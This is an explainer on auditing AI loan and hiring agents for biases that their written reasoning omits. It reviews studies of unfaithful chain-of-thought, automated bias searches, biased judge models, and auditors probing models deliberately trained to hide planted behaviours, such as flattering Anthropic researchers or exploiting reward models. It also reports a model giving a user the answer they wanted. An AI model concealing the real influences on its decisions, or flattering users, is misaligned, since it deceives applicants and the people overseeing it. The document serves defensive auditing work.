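In four open-weight models, the edit reduced gaps of up to 11 percentage points to under 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the only signal of race was a line about membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college also signals prestige and region, but Karvonen and Marks had derived the direction from separate texts that signalled race through names and explicit statements. The smaller gap after the edit is therefore good evidence that race caused much of the original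 gap.

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open-weight models, so they did not show that the same kind of representation affected Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on the 63 CVs. An edit can also remove more than intended. Editing lowered Gemma 3 12B's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points, though the other three models lost about 1 point or less. A lender that rents its model through a provider's interface usually can't make such edits and has to rely on reruns.

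Zaman and Srivastava also decoded the intermediate layers of models whose reasoning never mentioned the professor in the hint. They found hint-related words such as "professor" among the most likely, often at the start of a new reasoning step. This shows that information about the hint was present while the model wrote, but not that it changed the answer.

### How much trust written reasoning deserves

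To find out whether reasoning that omits a hint still carries its effect, Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let x be the question, c the reasoning written without the hint, and x_h and c_h the versions with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

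The direct effect is measured by adding the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint but inserting the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three tasks, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. In the loan case, the equivalent would be reasoning that never mentions gender but describes the same job history as "steady" for a woman and "limited" for a man.

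Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such reasoning is often incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. They also found that Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. The rate for any single explanation could still be low, since a 13% chance per attempt would give a 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89% chance of at least one mention in 16. Extra attempts barely helped the three small models mention hints in metadata or formatting.

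Their distinction is useful to an engineer, because reasoning that carries a bias can show which facts the agent interprets differently. It matters much less to an applicant, who receives one explanation and can't tell from it that gender affected the decision.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* credits Emmons and colleagues (2025) with observing that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Karvonen and Marks suggest something similar about their own results, where screening a CV takes little step-by-step work, so a model can easily write a plausible justification for whatever it decides. However, they did not compare easy and hard tasks.

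In a loan decision, adding up sixty days of transactions and dividing the debts by the income is hard to do in one step, so the written sums probably contribute to the result, but deciding whether a 38% ratio is acceptable takes no written steps. The lender can test each part by changing a figure in the reasoning, or by replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis, and checking whether the decision changes. The length of the reasoning is a poor guide to whether it affected the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites 2026 work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

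### Checking the loan agent's explanations

The lender has 85 pairs on which the agent's decision flipped when the name changed. Some of those flips would have happened without any change of name. Before counting how many of the explanations mention gender, the lender should rerun both versions of each pair, perhaps 20 times, and keep the pairs whose approval rates clearly differ. It should calculate those rates from the new runs only, since it chose these pairs because they had flipped before. With 85 comparisons, it also needs a stricter threshold for significance.

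A judge model then reads the explanations from both versions, one at a time. The lender should hide the decision from the judge so that it doesn't guess the cause from the outcome. Gema and colleagues likewise hid the final answer from the judge that read the reasoning. The judge should label gender as cited, dismissed or unmentioned, and quote the sentence that supports the label. Its instructions should state that writing "she" or "Emma earns $60,000" does not cite gender as a reason.

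The lender should run the same judge on explanations from pairs in which the name did not affect the decision. If the agent cites gender just as often in those pairs, its citations do not reflect a real influence. Some providers supply only a summary of a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did for o4-mini in the study by Balasubramanian and colleagues. The summary may omit a factor that the original contained, so the lender's result applies only to the summary.

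People need to check the judge's labels, and the agreement rate alone is misleading when few explanations mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the explanations it flagged as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of those that did. These figures imply that about 16% of the explanations mentioned the hint, so a judge that always answered "not mentioned" would have agreed with the human labels 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their main tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

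The lender can have two people label a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include enough flagged explanations to measure errors in both directions. The results then allow a correction:

true citation rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of explanations as citing gender. If it detects 80% of real citations and wrongly flags 5% of explanations that don't cite gender, the corrected rate is (8 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 4%, half the flagged rate. If gender clearly affected these decisions but the agent cites it in only 4% of explanations, gender is an uncited factor, meaning one that shifts decisions but rarely appears among the stated reasons.

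### Training models to give more faithful reasons

Asking a model for better explanations helps only a little. Gema and colleagues told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and describe how it shaped the answer. The gap between tool results and user messages narrowed in seven of the 15 models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the reasoning became less open about the user's messages. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help either.

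Hase and Potts (2026) tried training instead, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A model answers the same question with and without a planted cue, such as the user's opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the first model's answer to the version without it. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. Otherwise, the first model makes up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful rewrites more likely and the originals less likely.

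A model could cheat by always blaming the cue, so the main score penalises false claims as well as omissions:

score = √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the simulator detected 12% of the cue's real influences before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. On another model, Qwen3-235B, training scored 25 points higher than the best instructions Hase and Potts tried. Training usually lowered the accuracy of the models' answers by 1 or 2 points.

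More faithful reasoning does not make the decision better. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user and called the act minor. After training, it still gave the answer the user wanted, but it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it would adjust its answer to fit the user's view.

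Other kinds of influence stayed largely hidden. When a cue argued against an answer, such as by marking an option as incorrect, Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57%. For cues that favoured an answer, it rose from 34% to 72%. Hase and Potts also trained on more general variations, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy on these improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four sets of questions the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on planted cues did not carry over to these variations, or the other way round.

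This pattern suggests that the models learned to report certain kinds of influence rather than to explain themselves in general. Hase and Potts tested models on exam-style questions, not decisions about applicants, so it is unknown whether an agent trained this way would cite an applicant's name when it had changed the decision. A lender that trains its agent on planted cues should then repeat the name swap and count again how often the agent cites the name.

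## Searching for biases that nobody listed in advance

The lender found the effect of names because its policy required it to look at gender. A list of forbidden factors is a good place to start, but it contains only what someone has thought of. Few lenders would have listed formal writing, which made Gemma 3 27B more likely to approve a loan. A list made for one task can also be misleading for another. Arcuschin and colleagues found that three models approved fewer loan applications when the English contained frequent errors, and that they rarely gave the errors as a reason. In a hiring test, good English raised approvals by 21.5 points, but the model cited this openly in 79% of its responses.

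Their pipeline searches for such factors automatically. It needs a set of cases, the agent's decisions and written reasons, and several other language models to propose factors, edit cases and judge the results. It does not need access to the internals of the agent's model.

### From a pile of cases to a short list

The search has seven steps:

1. Group similar cases and pick a few from each group.
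2. Ask a language model which factors in those cases might influence a decision.
3. Have another model write edited pairs for each factor.
4. Remove factors whose edits also change something else.
5. Remove factors that the agent openly cites.
6. Test the remaining factors on growing numbers of pairs, stopping early when the result is clear.
7. Report the factors that shift decisions and rarely appear among the stated reasons.

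Arcuschin and colleagues sorted each task's cases into ten groups and took three from each. They gave the proposing model, OpenAI's o3, only these 30 cases and none of the tested models' decisions. They asked it which factors a biased or dishonest person might use without admitting it, and told it to pay special attention to protected attributes. For each factor, o3 wrote one instruction for adding it to a text and one for removing it. GPT-4.1 mini used these instructions to write the pairs.

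GPT-5.2 then rated up to 100 pairs per factor from 1 to 5 for how cleanly they isolated it. A factor stayed in the search if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5. In the loan task, the search for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowed as follows:

| Point in the search | Factors left |
|---|---|
| o3 has made its proposals | 256 |
| Duplicates removed | 191 |
| Factors with confounded edits removed | 152 |
| Factors cited on unedited applications removed | 84 |
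| Factors cited when the decision flipped removed | 25 |
| Statistical test passed | 3 |

The check for confounded edits removed 20% of factors in the loan task but 65% in hiring, because CVs are harder to edit cleanly. For example, to make a candidate seem older, GPT-4.1 mini added jobs from twenty years ago, which also gave the candidate more experience. None of the sampled pairs was acceptable, so the pipeline dropped that test of age. The model may still be biased on a factor removed at this point, because the factor was never tested. If a policy forbids the use of age, someone has to write a better edit by hand, such as changing only the stated age.

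### When a factor counts as uncited

For a factor c, let x⁺ be a case with the factor added and x⁻ the same case with it removed. Let D⁺ be the set of pairs in which the agent approves only x⁺, and D⁻ the set in which it approves only x⁻. The factor is uncited if it meets both of these conditions:

- |D⁺| and |D⁻| differ by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test with a corrected threshold.
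- (flipped pairs in which the agent cites c) / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|) ≤ 0.30.

A flipped pair counts as citing c if either of its two explanations gives c as a reason. Dismissing c as irrelevant also counts, but repeating a fact from the file does not. The citation rate for the religion effect in Claude Sonnet 4 was 12.4%. The 30% limit is a judgement call, but only 8% of the factors that reached the check on flipped pairs had citation rates between 20% and 40%.

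The pipeline can miss a bias because it counts a factor as cited even when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, sometimes noted a loan applicant's demographics and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The pipeline would then drop demographics as a cited factor, even if they had affected the decision. A lender should record dismissals separately and keep testing the dismissed factors.

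### Testing in stages

Running the tested models on edited pairs accounted for about 70% of the study's cost. The pipeline therefore starts each factor with about 200 pairs and keeps doubling the number. Checking the results repeatedly would normally produce extra false alarms, so the early thresholds have to be much stricter than the final one. The pipeline sets them with a rule called O'Brien–Fleming alpha spending:

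α(t) = 2 [1 − Φ(z / √t)]

Here t is the share of the available pairs used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value that corresponds to the final threshold. If that threshold is p < 0.001, z is 3.29, and the test stops early only if the p-value is below about 0.00000000005 after a quarter of the pairs or about 0.000003 after half. Only a very clear effect ends the test early, and almost all of the permitted error is left for the final check.

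Once a factor has produced at least 25 flips, the pipeline also simulates how likely it is to reach significance by the end, and drops it if the chance is below 1%. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that the two rules cut the total cost by about a third. The whole study cost about $5,000 at January 2026 prices, or $97 per reported bias. They expect a run with 1,000 cases, 100 factors and a single model to cost roughly $90 to $550, depending mostly on the model's price.

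### What the search found

The pipeline reported 52 uncited biases across seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the effects of race, ethnicity and religion favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases, but they have no direct evidence for this.

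Many of the 52 are the same bias tested with different edits. Claude Sonnet 4's six results in hiring, for example, consist of four tests of gender and two of race. Only six of the 52 concern anything else:

| Factor | Task | Model | Effect on approvals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish ability | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| English proficiency | Loans | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 |
| English proficiency | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
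| English proficiency | Loans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 12B | 3.3 |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |

An ordinary list of protected attributes would have covered the other 46. The instruction to pay special attention to such attributes may partly explain this. The six new results are still useful to a lender, because five of them concern loans and a policy might not have mentioned them.

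These new biases may be specific to a task. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested the factors on other tasks, Spanish did not significantly affect loan decisions, nor did formal tone affect hiring. They also compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin in hiring. Spanish raised approvals by 3.5 to 5.0 points and French by at most 2.0, which suggests that the models were responding to ethnicity or culture as well as language skill. But no result in this comparison passed the corrected significance threshold. The comparison covered four models but not QwQ-32B, so that model's preference for Spanish remains unexplained.

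Grok 4.1 Fast had only three uncited biases, partly because it often discussed applicants' race openly. For one race factor in admissions, its citation rate on unedited applications was 67.5%, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Of the 30 factors reported for at least one other model, 27 were missing from Grok's results, 10 because it cited them and 17 because it showed no significant effect.

Arcuschin and colleagues write that the underlying biases still exist in Grok's admissions decisions. Their evidence is thin, because the pipeline dropped 69 of the 79 admissions factors before giving Grok any edited pairs. Grok's remarks about race make an effect plausible but do not show that there was one.

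### How well the validation supports the results

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the pipeline catches known biases by planting them in Gemma 3 27B through its prompt. They took 20 factors from the loan task and told the model to favour one direction or the other, either secretly or openly, which gave 80 cases. The pipeline handled 74 of them correctly (92.5%). It filtered out all 40 open biases and found 34 of the 40 secret ones (85%, with a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 93%). It missed the other six because the model checking for citations wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the factor.

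This was an easy test. The secret instructions told the model to always approve applications with one version of the factor and always reject those with the other, which should produce effects far larger than 3 points. The pipeline had also proposed all 20 factors itself, so the test does not measure how often the pipeline would propose the right factor. The test also does not give a false-alarm rate, because every case contained a planted bias.

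The checks against human judgement are more mixed. Two of the researchers labelled 100 explanations for whether they cited a factor. GPT-5 mini, which did this job in the pipeline, agreed with their consensus on 84%. Its Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.67, compared with 0.74 between the two researchers. GPT-4.1 mini scored higher, at 90% and 0.79. GPT-5 mini's errors were mostly citations that the researchers did not see, which make the pipeline miss real biases rather than report false ones.

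GPT-5.2's ratings of the edits on a five-point scale came within one point of a person's on 80% of 75 pairs. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people rating at random would be within one point 52% of the time, and the one-point difference between a 3 and a 4 decides whether a pair is acceptable.

Arcuschin and colleagues also ran the whole loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B with different random seeds. The search found a gender bias every time, preferences for good English and formal tone four times, and a preference for minority ethnicity twice. No run contradicted another, but a single run can miss a bias. If each run has a 40% chance of finding one, three independent runs have a 1 − 0.6³ = 78% chance of finding it at least once. More runs also produce more false alarms, so the lender should use new files to confirm any bias they find.

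Only 35 of the 52 published intervals exclude zero, but the intervals are too wide because they ignore the pairing. For Claude Sonnet 4's religion effect, the published interval is 0.4 to 7.0 points, while the p-value from McNemar's test implies about 2.2 to 5.2.

A more serious gap is that the study has no matched paraphrase baseline. One of its own checks shows why this matters. The researchers had the edits for nine hiring factors rewritten three times and tested each set on Gemma 3 12B. The effects never changed direction, but the four factors chosen as significant biases shifted approvals by an average of 1.6 points, less than the 2.0-point average for the five chosen as non-significant, such as willingness to relocate. A factor's absence from the final list is therefore poor evidence that it has no effect.

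All 27 estimates in that check were positive, which may have been because the version with the factor added read better. For gender, other results make this explanation less likely. In hiring, GPT-4.1's approval rate for CVs rose 2.9 points when the edit added signs that the candidate was a woman, and fell 3.0 points when it added signs that the candidate was a man. If added text helped in general, the approval rate would have risen in both cases.

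Formal tone has no such safeguard, because changing the tone means rewriting much of the application. In the published excerpts from the vacation loan application, only the formal version calls the trip much-needed and mentions the applicant's family. A lender could compare that rewrite with another that changes as much of the text but keeps the casual tone.

### Factors that the proposing model does not think of

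The search can't find a factor that o3 never proposed. A lender can add suggestions from loan officers and customers' complaints. It can also show the proposing model pairs of past files with similar finances but different decisions, and ask what else differs. It should then test the suggestions on other files, because a pattern found in one set of files will tend to look significant in that set even if it arose by chance. If the agent uses tools, the sample should include what the tools return, such as bank transactions.

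A longer list also makes each factor harder to confirm. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested 281 factors on Gemma 2 9B, the corrected significance threshold fell to about 0.00018, so a 2.2-point preference for women with a p-value of 0.003 did not pass.

Other searches revise their proposals as they go. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine possible biases in reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. They found that one leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, often favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented content. The paper also presents evidence that repeated refinement works better than generating one large batch of proposals and keeping the best. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from the scores. It derived six possible biases from 50 pairs of scored answers, including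 preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

A model that refines its own ideas may not move past its first one. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models three numbers that followed a hidden rule. To find the rule, the models could propose other triples and learn whether they fitted. They often proposed triples that matched their current guess instead of ones that could disprove it. Instructions, such as to consider counterexamples, raised the average success rate in finding the rule from 42% to 56%. If a model proposes that formal tone affects loan decisions, the lender should likewise ask it for a case that could disprove this, such as a casual application as detailed as the formal one.

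### Biases in the models used as judges

The pipeline uses language models to judge edits and citations, and most explanation systems would need a similar judge to check stated reasons in bulk. These judges have their own biases, which *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for automatically. In that study, the judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

The search begins with seven known biases, such as a preference for long answers. A larger "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers to appeal to one of these biases. When the judge picks a wrong answer, the program prompts it to explain its reasons in more detail. The teacher then uses that explanation to suggest further biases that might explain the mistake. To test a suggestion, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs about maths, code, logic and general knowledge.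 If the judge then makes more errors, the bias joins the list. The cycle runs up to four times.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that exactly match a source's wording. The rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

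The number of biases is less reliable than the overall rise in errors. Lai and colleagues describe no significance test and count any increase in errors as a bias, so a rewrite with no real effect would pass almost half the time. If 15% of the verdicts on 620 pairs change at random, the error rate typically moves by about 1.6 points. The most biases, 48, were found for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose original error rate of 48.6% was close to guessing. Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger models have fewer biases, but weaker models may also produce more false discoveries. Chance can't explain all of the increase in errors, since the average rise was at least 4.5 points for every model.

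Length may account for much of the rest. On another set of questions, the rewrites raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. They take the remaining 3 points as evidence that length is not the main cause, although 86% of the increase had disappeared. The cuts may also have removed some of the wording that carried the bias, so the experiment doesn't show whether length is the main cause.

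Lai and colleagues built a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, from 1,178 rewritten pairs. Four of the five stronger models they tried did no better than guessing, and GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time. The test included only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, had already misjudged in both orders, so these figures do not estimate how often a judge errs in ordinary use. They do show that biases found in a very small model can also cause errors in much larger ones.

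In an explanation system, the judge's labels may depend on how an explanation is written. A judge that favours polished prose might label a well-written explanation as citing gender as a reason when it only mentions gender. If the loan agent writes longer explanations for rejections than for approvals, the judge's errors could differ between the two and be mistaken for a difference in the agent's behaviour. *BiasScope* tested choices between two answers, so its error rates don't apply to labels on a single explanation. The lender can measure the problem by making human-labelled explanations longer or more polished, without changing what they say about gender, and counting how many of the judge's labels change.

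### Planting a bias to test the auditor

A planted bias can also test whether an auditor thinks of the right factor. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to admit it. An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model without knowing what to look for, then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

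The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Even these figures overstate the auditor's performance, because a run could count as a success with nine wrong guesses out of ten, whereas a lender would have to investigate all ten.

The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and been trained most strongly not to confess, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. The 85% detection rate that Arcuschin and colleagues measured for biases planted by instruction may therefore not apply to biases a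 model picked up in ordinary training.

One planted behaviour resembles the lender's problem: the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The chat-only auditor rarely discovered this, because it had to think of claiming to work at Anthropic. When another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

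Four teams of human auditors faced a similar test, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). They investigated a model that its developers had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it did so, and three of the teams found the hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues released a similar model so that others can try their tools on it.

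The lender can run its own version of this test with a bias of realistic size. It instructs a copy of the loan agent to approve applicants who mention owning a dog and reject those who don't. Sending a random 4% of the edited pairs to that copy and the rest to the normal agent produces an effect of about 4 percentage points. The people running the search should not know which factor the lender planted. In other runs, the lender replaces each edited pair with two identical copies of one file, so any bias the search reports is a false alarm.

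## Checking decisions while the agent is in use

Before launch, the lender could choose 1,000 test files and rerun each one as often as it liked. Once the loan agent is deciding real applications, cases arrive one at a time, and an applicant may want an explanation the same day. Reruns also cost money. If one run takes 30 calls to the model, checking a single decision with 40 reruns takes 1,200 calls. And because providers release new model versions and withdraw old ones, the agent may later be using a different model from the one the lender tested.

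The lender also seldom learns whether a decision was right. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to judge agents in this position. They track two measures for each decision, the evidence for and against its being right, and combine them into upper and lower bounds on the share of right decisions. Repayments could provide such evidence for approved loans, but rejected applicants make none. If 45% of decisions are rejections, the bounds will stay at least 45 percentage points apart on average. Tests for bias and inconsistency avoid this problem because they don't require knowing the correct answers.

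### What one decision can reveal

A checker has five main ways to examine a single decision:

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | How often the decision changes by chance | What the decision depends on |
| Reverse the order of options | Whether order matters in this case | Whether it matters in others |
| Edit one factor and rerun | Whether that edit changes this decision | Whether the factor or its wording did it |
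| Compare with similar past cases | Whether the decision is unusual | Whether an unlisted difference justifies it |
| Read which data the agent opened | What the agent could have used | Whether it used it |

Repeating the run comes first, because the results of the other reruns are hard to interpret without it. Even if the agent rejects the case in all 20 of 20 repeats, its true approval rate could still be as high as about 14%. The order check takes little extra work, since the checker can reverse the options in half of the repeats.

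Comparing past cases doesn't require rerunning the agent. The lender could look up the 30 earlier applicants whose income, debts and credit score were closest to this one's. If the agent approved 28 of them, the lender should check the rejection, though a recent bankruptcy that the search ignored may justify it. The comparison can hide a bias against casually written applications if the search also matches on writing style, because it will then compare them only with each other and frequent rejections will look normal. Past decisions are a fair comparison only if the same version of the agent made them. A program can also search the records of past decisions for preference cycles.

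Editing one factor gives the most direct evidence, but it takes more runs than people expect. Suppose the agent rejected James, who suspects that it would have approved a woman with the same finances. The lender runs his file 20 times with a woman's name and gets 14 approvals, then 20 times with his own name and gets 9. Approval rates of 70% and 45% look very different. The chi-square test compares the counts with what chance would produce:

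χ² = 40 × (14 × 11 − 6 × 9)² / (20 × 20 × 23 × 17) = 2.56

This gives a p-value of about 0.11. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.20. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly −5 to 55 points, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. It would be just as wrong to tell James that his name made no difference.

If the true gap were 25 points, the lender would need about 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a gap of 3.5 points, the average effect in its earlier test, the lender would need about 3,200 runs of each version on a file near the borderline. Rerunning one file can therefore reveal a strong influence on that file, but will rarely reveal one as weak as the average.

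### What a data-access log can show

Logging which records an agent opens takes very few resources. In a study of personal shopping agents, Priyanshu and colleagues logged every tool call with its inputs, including searches, blocked requests and refused attempts to open emails. However, raising an alarm whenever the agent opens a sensitive record may not be a reliable way to detect bias.

But an agent that opens data does not necessarily use it. GPT-5-nano, for example, usually read users' finances but barely changed its recommendations. An alarm of this kind can also go off every time. Six of the 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, opened the financial record in every trial where it was available. Their average price gaps between rich and poor users ranged from $92 to $198 for flights, so the alarm could not have separated the larger gaps from the smaller ones or identified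 the trials in which wealth changed the list.

The log is more useful for ruling out influences on a decision. A record can't have influenced the final decision if the agent opened it only afterward, and one it never opened can't have had a direct influence, although the agent may have found the same information elsewhere. The inputs to later tool calls can also suggest what influenced the agent. If a shopping agent opens a tax return and then searches only for business-class seats, the tax return may have shaped the search. The checker can test this by replacing the tax return with one showing a lower income and running the agent again.

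### Replaying a long run

Rerunning a decision is harder when the agent uses tools, because the tools may return different data the second time. If the loan agent requests the last sixty days of bank transactions, the same request a month later covers a different sixty days. The applicant's credit score may have changed as well. If the agent then reaches a different decision, the lender can't tell whether chance, the edited factor or the new data caused the change.

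A replay therefore needs the tool results from the original run, the same model version, instructions, memory and settings, and the date that the agent saw. The checker has to disable real actions, or the replay might send the applicant a second rejection letter. To edit a factor, the checker changes it in every saved result that contains it.

Saved results are enough to rerun a decision only if the agent repeats its earlier requests. On a second run, it might request an employment record that it skipped the first time, which the log won't contain. The best remedy is a frozen environment, a copy of all the data the agent could have reached, as it stood on the day of the decision. The fixed catalogues that Priyanshu and colleagues used served the same purpose, because changes in the data could not explain why two users got different lists.

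A lender that can't freeze its databases should stop the replay at the first request with no saved result and count that run separately. Dropping these runs without reporting them would bias the result, because the remaining runs are the most like the original. The replay software should match saved results by tool and input, not by order, since agents often make the same calls in a different order.

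To save money, the checker can keep the original run up to a chosen step and rerun only what follows. The checker can then tell whether the credit report changed the decision from that point on, but not whether the applicant's name had already affected which records the agent chose to open.

### Most alarms can be false

Lenders can't afford to replay every decision 40 times, so they will probably use a cheap automatic check first. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions, and an improper factor determines 200 of them. Suppose also that the check catches 85% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

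| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper factor decided the case | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| It did not | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 660 | 9,340 | 10,000 |

Of the 660 alarms, 170 are right, or about one in four. The check's error rates make it look accurate, but sound decisions are so much more common than faulty ones that 5% of the sound decisions outnumber 85% of the faulty ones. If only 20 decisions depended on the factor, about one alarm in 30 would be right.

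A second check can separate true alarms from false ones. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 169 cases, about 145 of them correctly, but missed cases would rise from 30 to 55. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because two judge models that read the same explanation may well misread it in the same way. Replays are a better second check because they produce new evidence. Replaying each flagged case 40 times takes 26,400 runs, compared with 400,000 for all the decisions, but will confirm only the stronger influences.

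The lender won't know that the true number of faulty decisions is 200, but it can estimate it with the correction used earlier for the judge's labels, which gives (6.6 − 5) / (85 − 5) = 2% of decisions. The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the check flags 6% of sound decisions instead of 5%, the same 660 alarms would mean only about 76 faulty ones. Finding missed cases by hand is also hard, because a random sample of 500 unflagged decisions would contain only one or two. Planted biases are a more practical way to measure how many faulty decisions the check misses.

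### Why repeated looks mislead

A stream of decisions can reveal a bias even when single decisions remain unclear. But running a significance test each week on everything collected so far, and raising an alarm when p falls below 0.05, makes a false alarm more likely with each test, as does checking after every batch of pairs. If there is no bias, five evenly spaced tests produce a false alarm about 14% of the time, ten tests 19% and twenty tests 25%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps testing is certain to get a false alarm eventually. The same problem would arise if the lender kept adding runs of James's file until the result became significant.

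Monitoring may go on for years, so it needs an anytime-valid test, one whose error rate stays within its set limit however often people check the results and whenever they stop. The search for unlisted biases used strict early thresholds to allow for repeated checks, but it had a fixed number of pairs and so a known end.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built such a test around an imaginary gambler who bets that a system is unfair. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before seeing each pair of decisions. The wealth then changes as follows:

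new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₂))

Y₁ and Y₂ are 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and λ is the stake. If the system treats both sides equally, the expected change in the gambler's wealth is zero whatever the stake. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm goes off at a wealth of 20. The limit applies to the whole test, so checking every day doesn't push the false-alarm rate above 5%.

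Chugg and colleagues compare real people from two groups, but the lender can also use the formula for name swaps. Each day it picks a few recent applications at random and runs each one twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. With a stake of 0.4 on women's names, a flip that favours the woman multiplies the wealth by 1.4, a flip that favours the man multiplies it by 0.6, and a pair with matching decisions leaves it unchanged. After 15 flips in favour of women and 4 in favour of men, the wealth is 1.4¹⁵ × 0.6⁴ = 20.2, and the lender gets an alarm. A single ordinary test on those 19 flips would give p = 0.02, so being able to check at any time requires some extra evidence.

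If the agent keeps flipping at the rate in the lender's earlier test (60 for women and 25 for men in every 1,000 pairs), the alarm should come after a little over 400 pairs on average. A fixed stake on women's names would miss a bias towards men. Chugg and colleagues instead start the stake at zero and adjust it after each result, between −0.5 and 0.5, so it can move in either direction.

Comparing the live decisions on men and women requires no reruns, but it measures the disparity between the groups rather than the effect of the name. It is also slow, because applicants vary so much. Even with the best possible stake, a betting test would need about 2,400 pairs of applicants to detect a gap of 3.5 percentage points between two groups with approval rates near 50%. With or without reruns, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, as it does in a fixed-size test.

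Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit default, census and health insurance data, and compared it with an ordinary test repeated after every batch of decisions. Without a correction, the ordinary test was faster in a few cases, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. With a correction that halved the significance threshold after each batch, it usually took longer than the betting test. They also replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and the betting test detected the change while keeping its false-alarm rate within the limit. The betting test may still miss a bias that appears briefly and then vanishes, because the wealth takes time to grow.

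### Tolerances and many factors at once

With enough data, a test for any difference will detect gaps too small to matter. A lender whose policy allows a gap of 1 percentage point can account for this by subtracting 0.01 from the difference in each round of the bet. It then needs a separate bet for each direction of the gap, and the threshold for each bet rises from 20 to 40.

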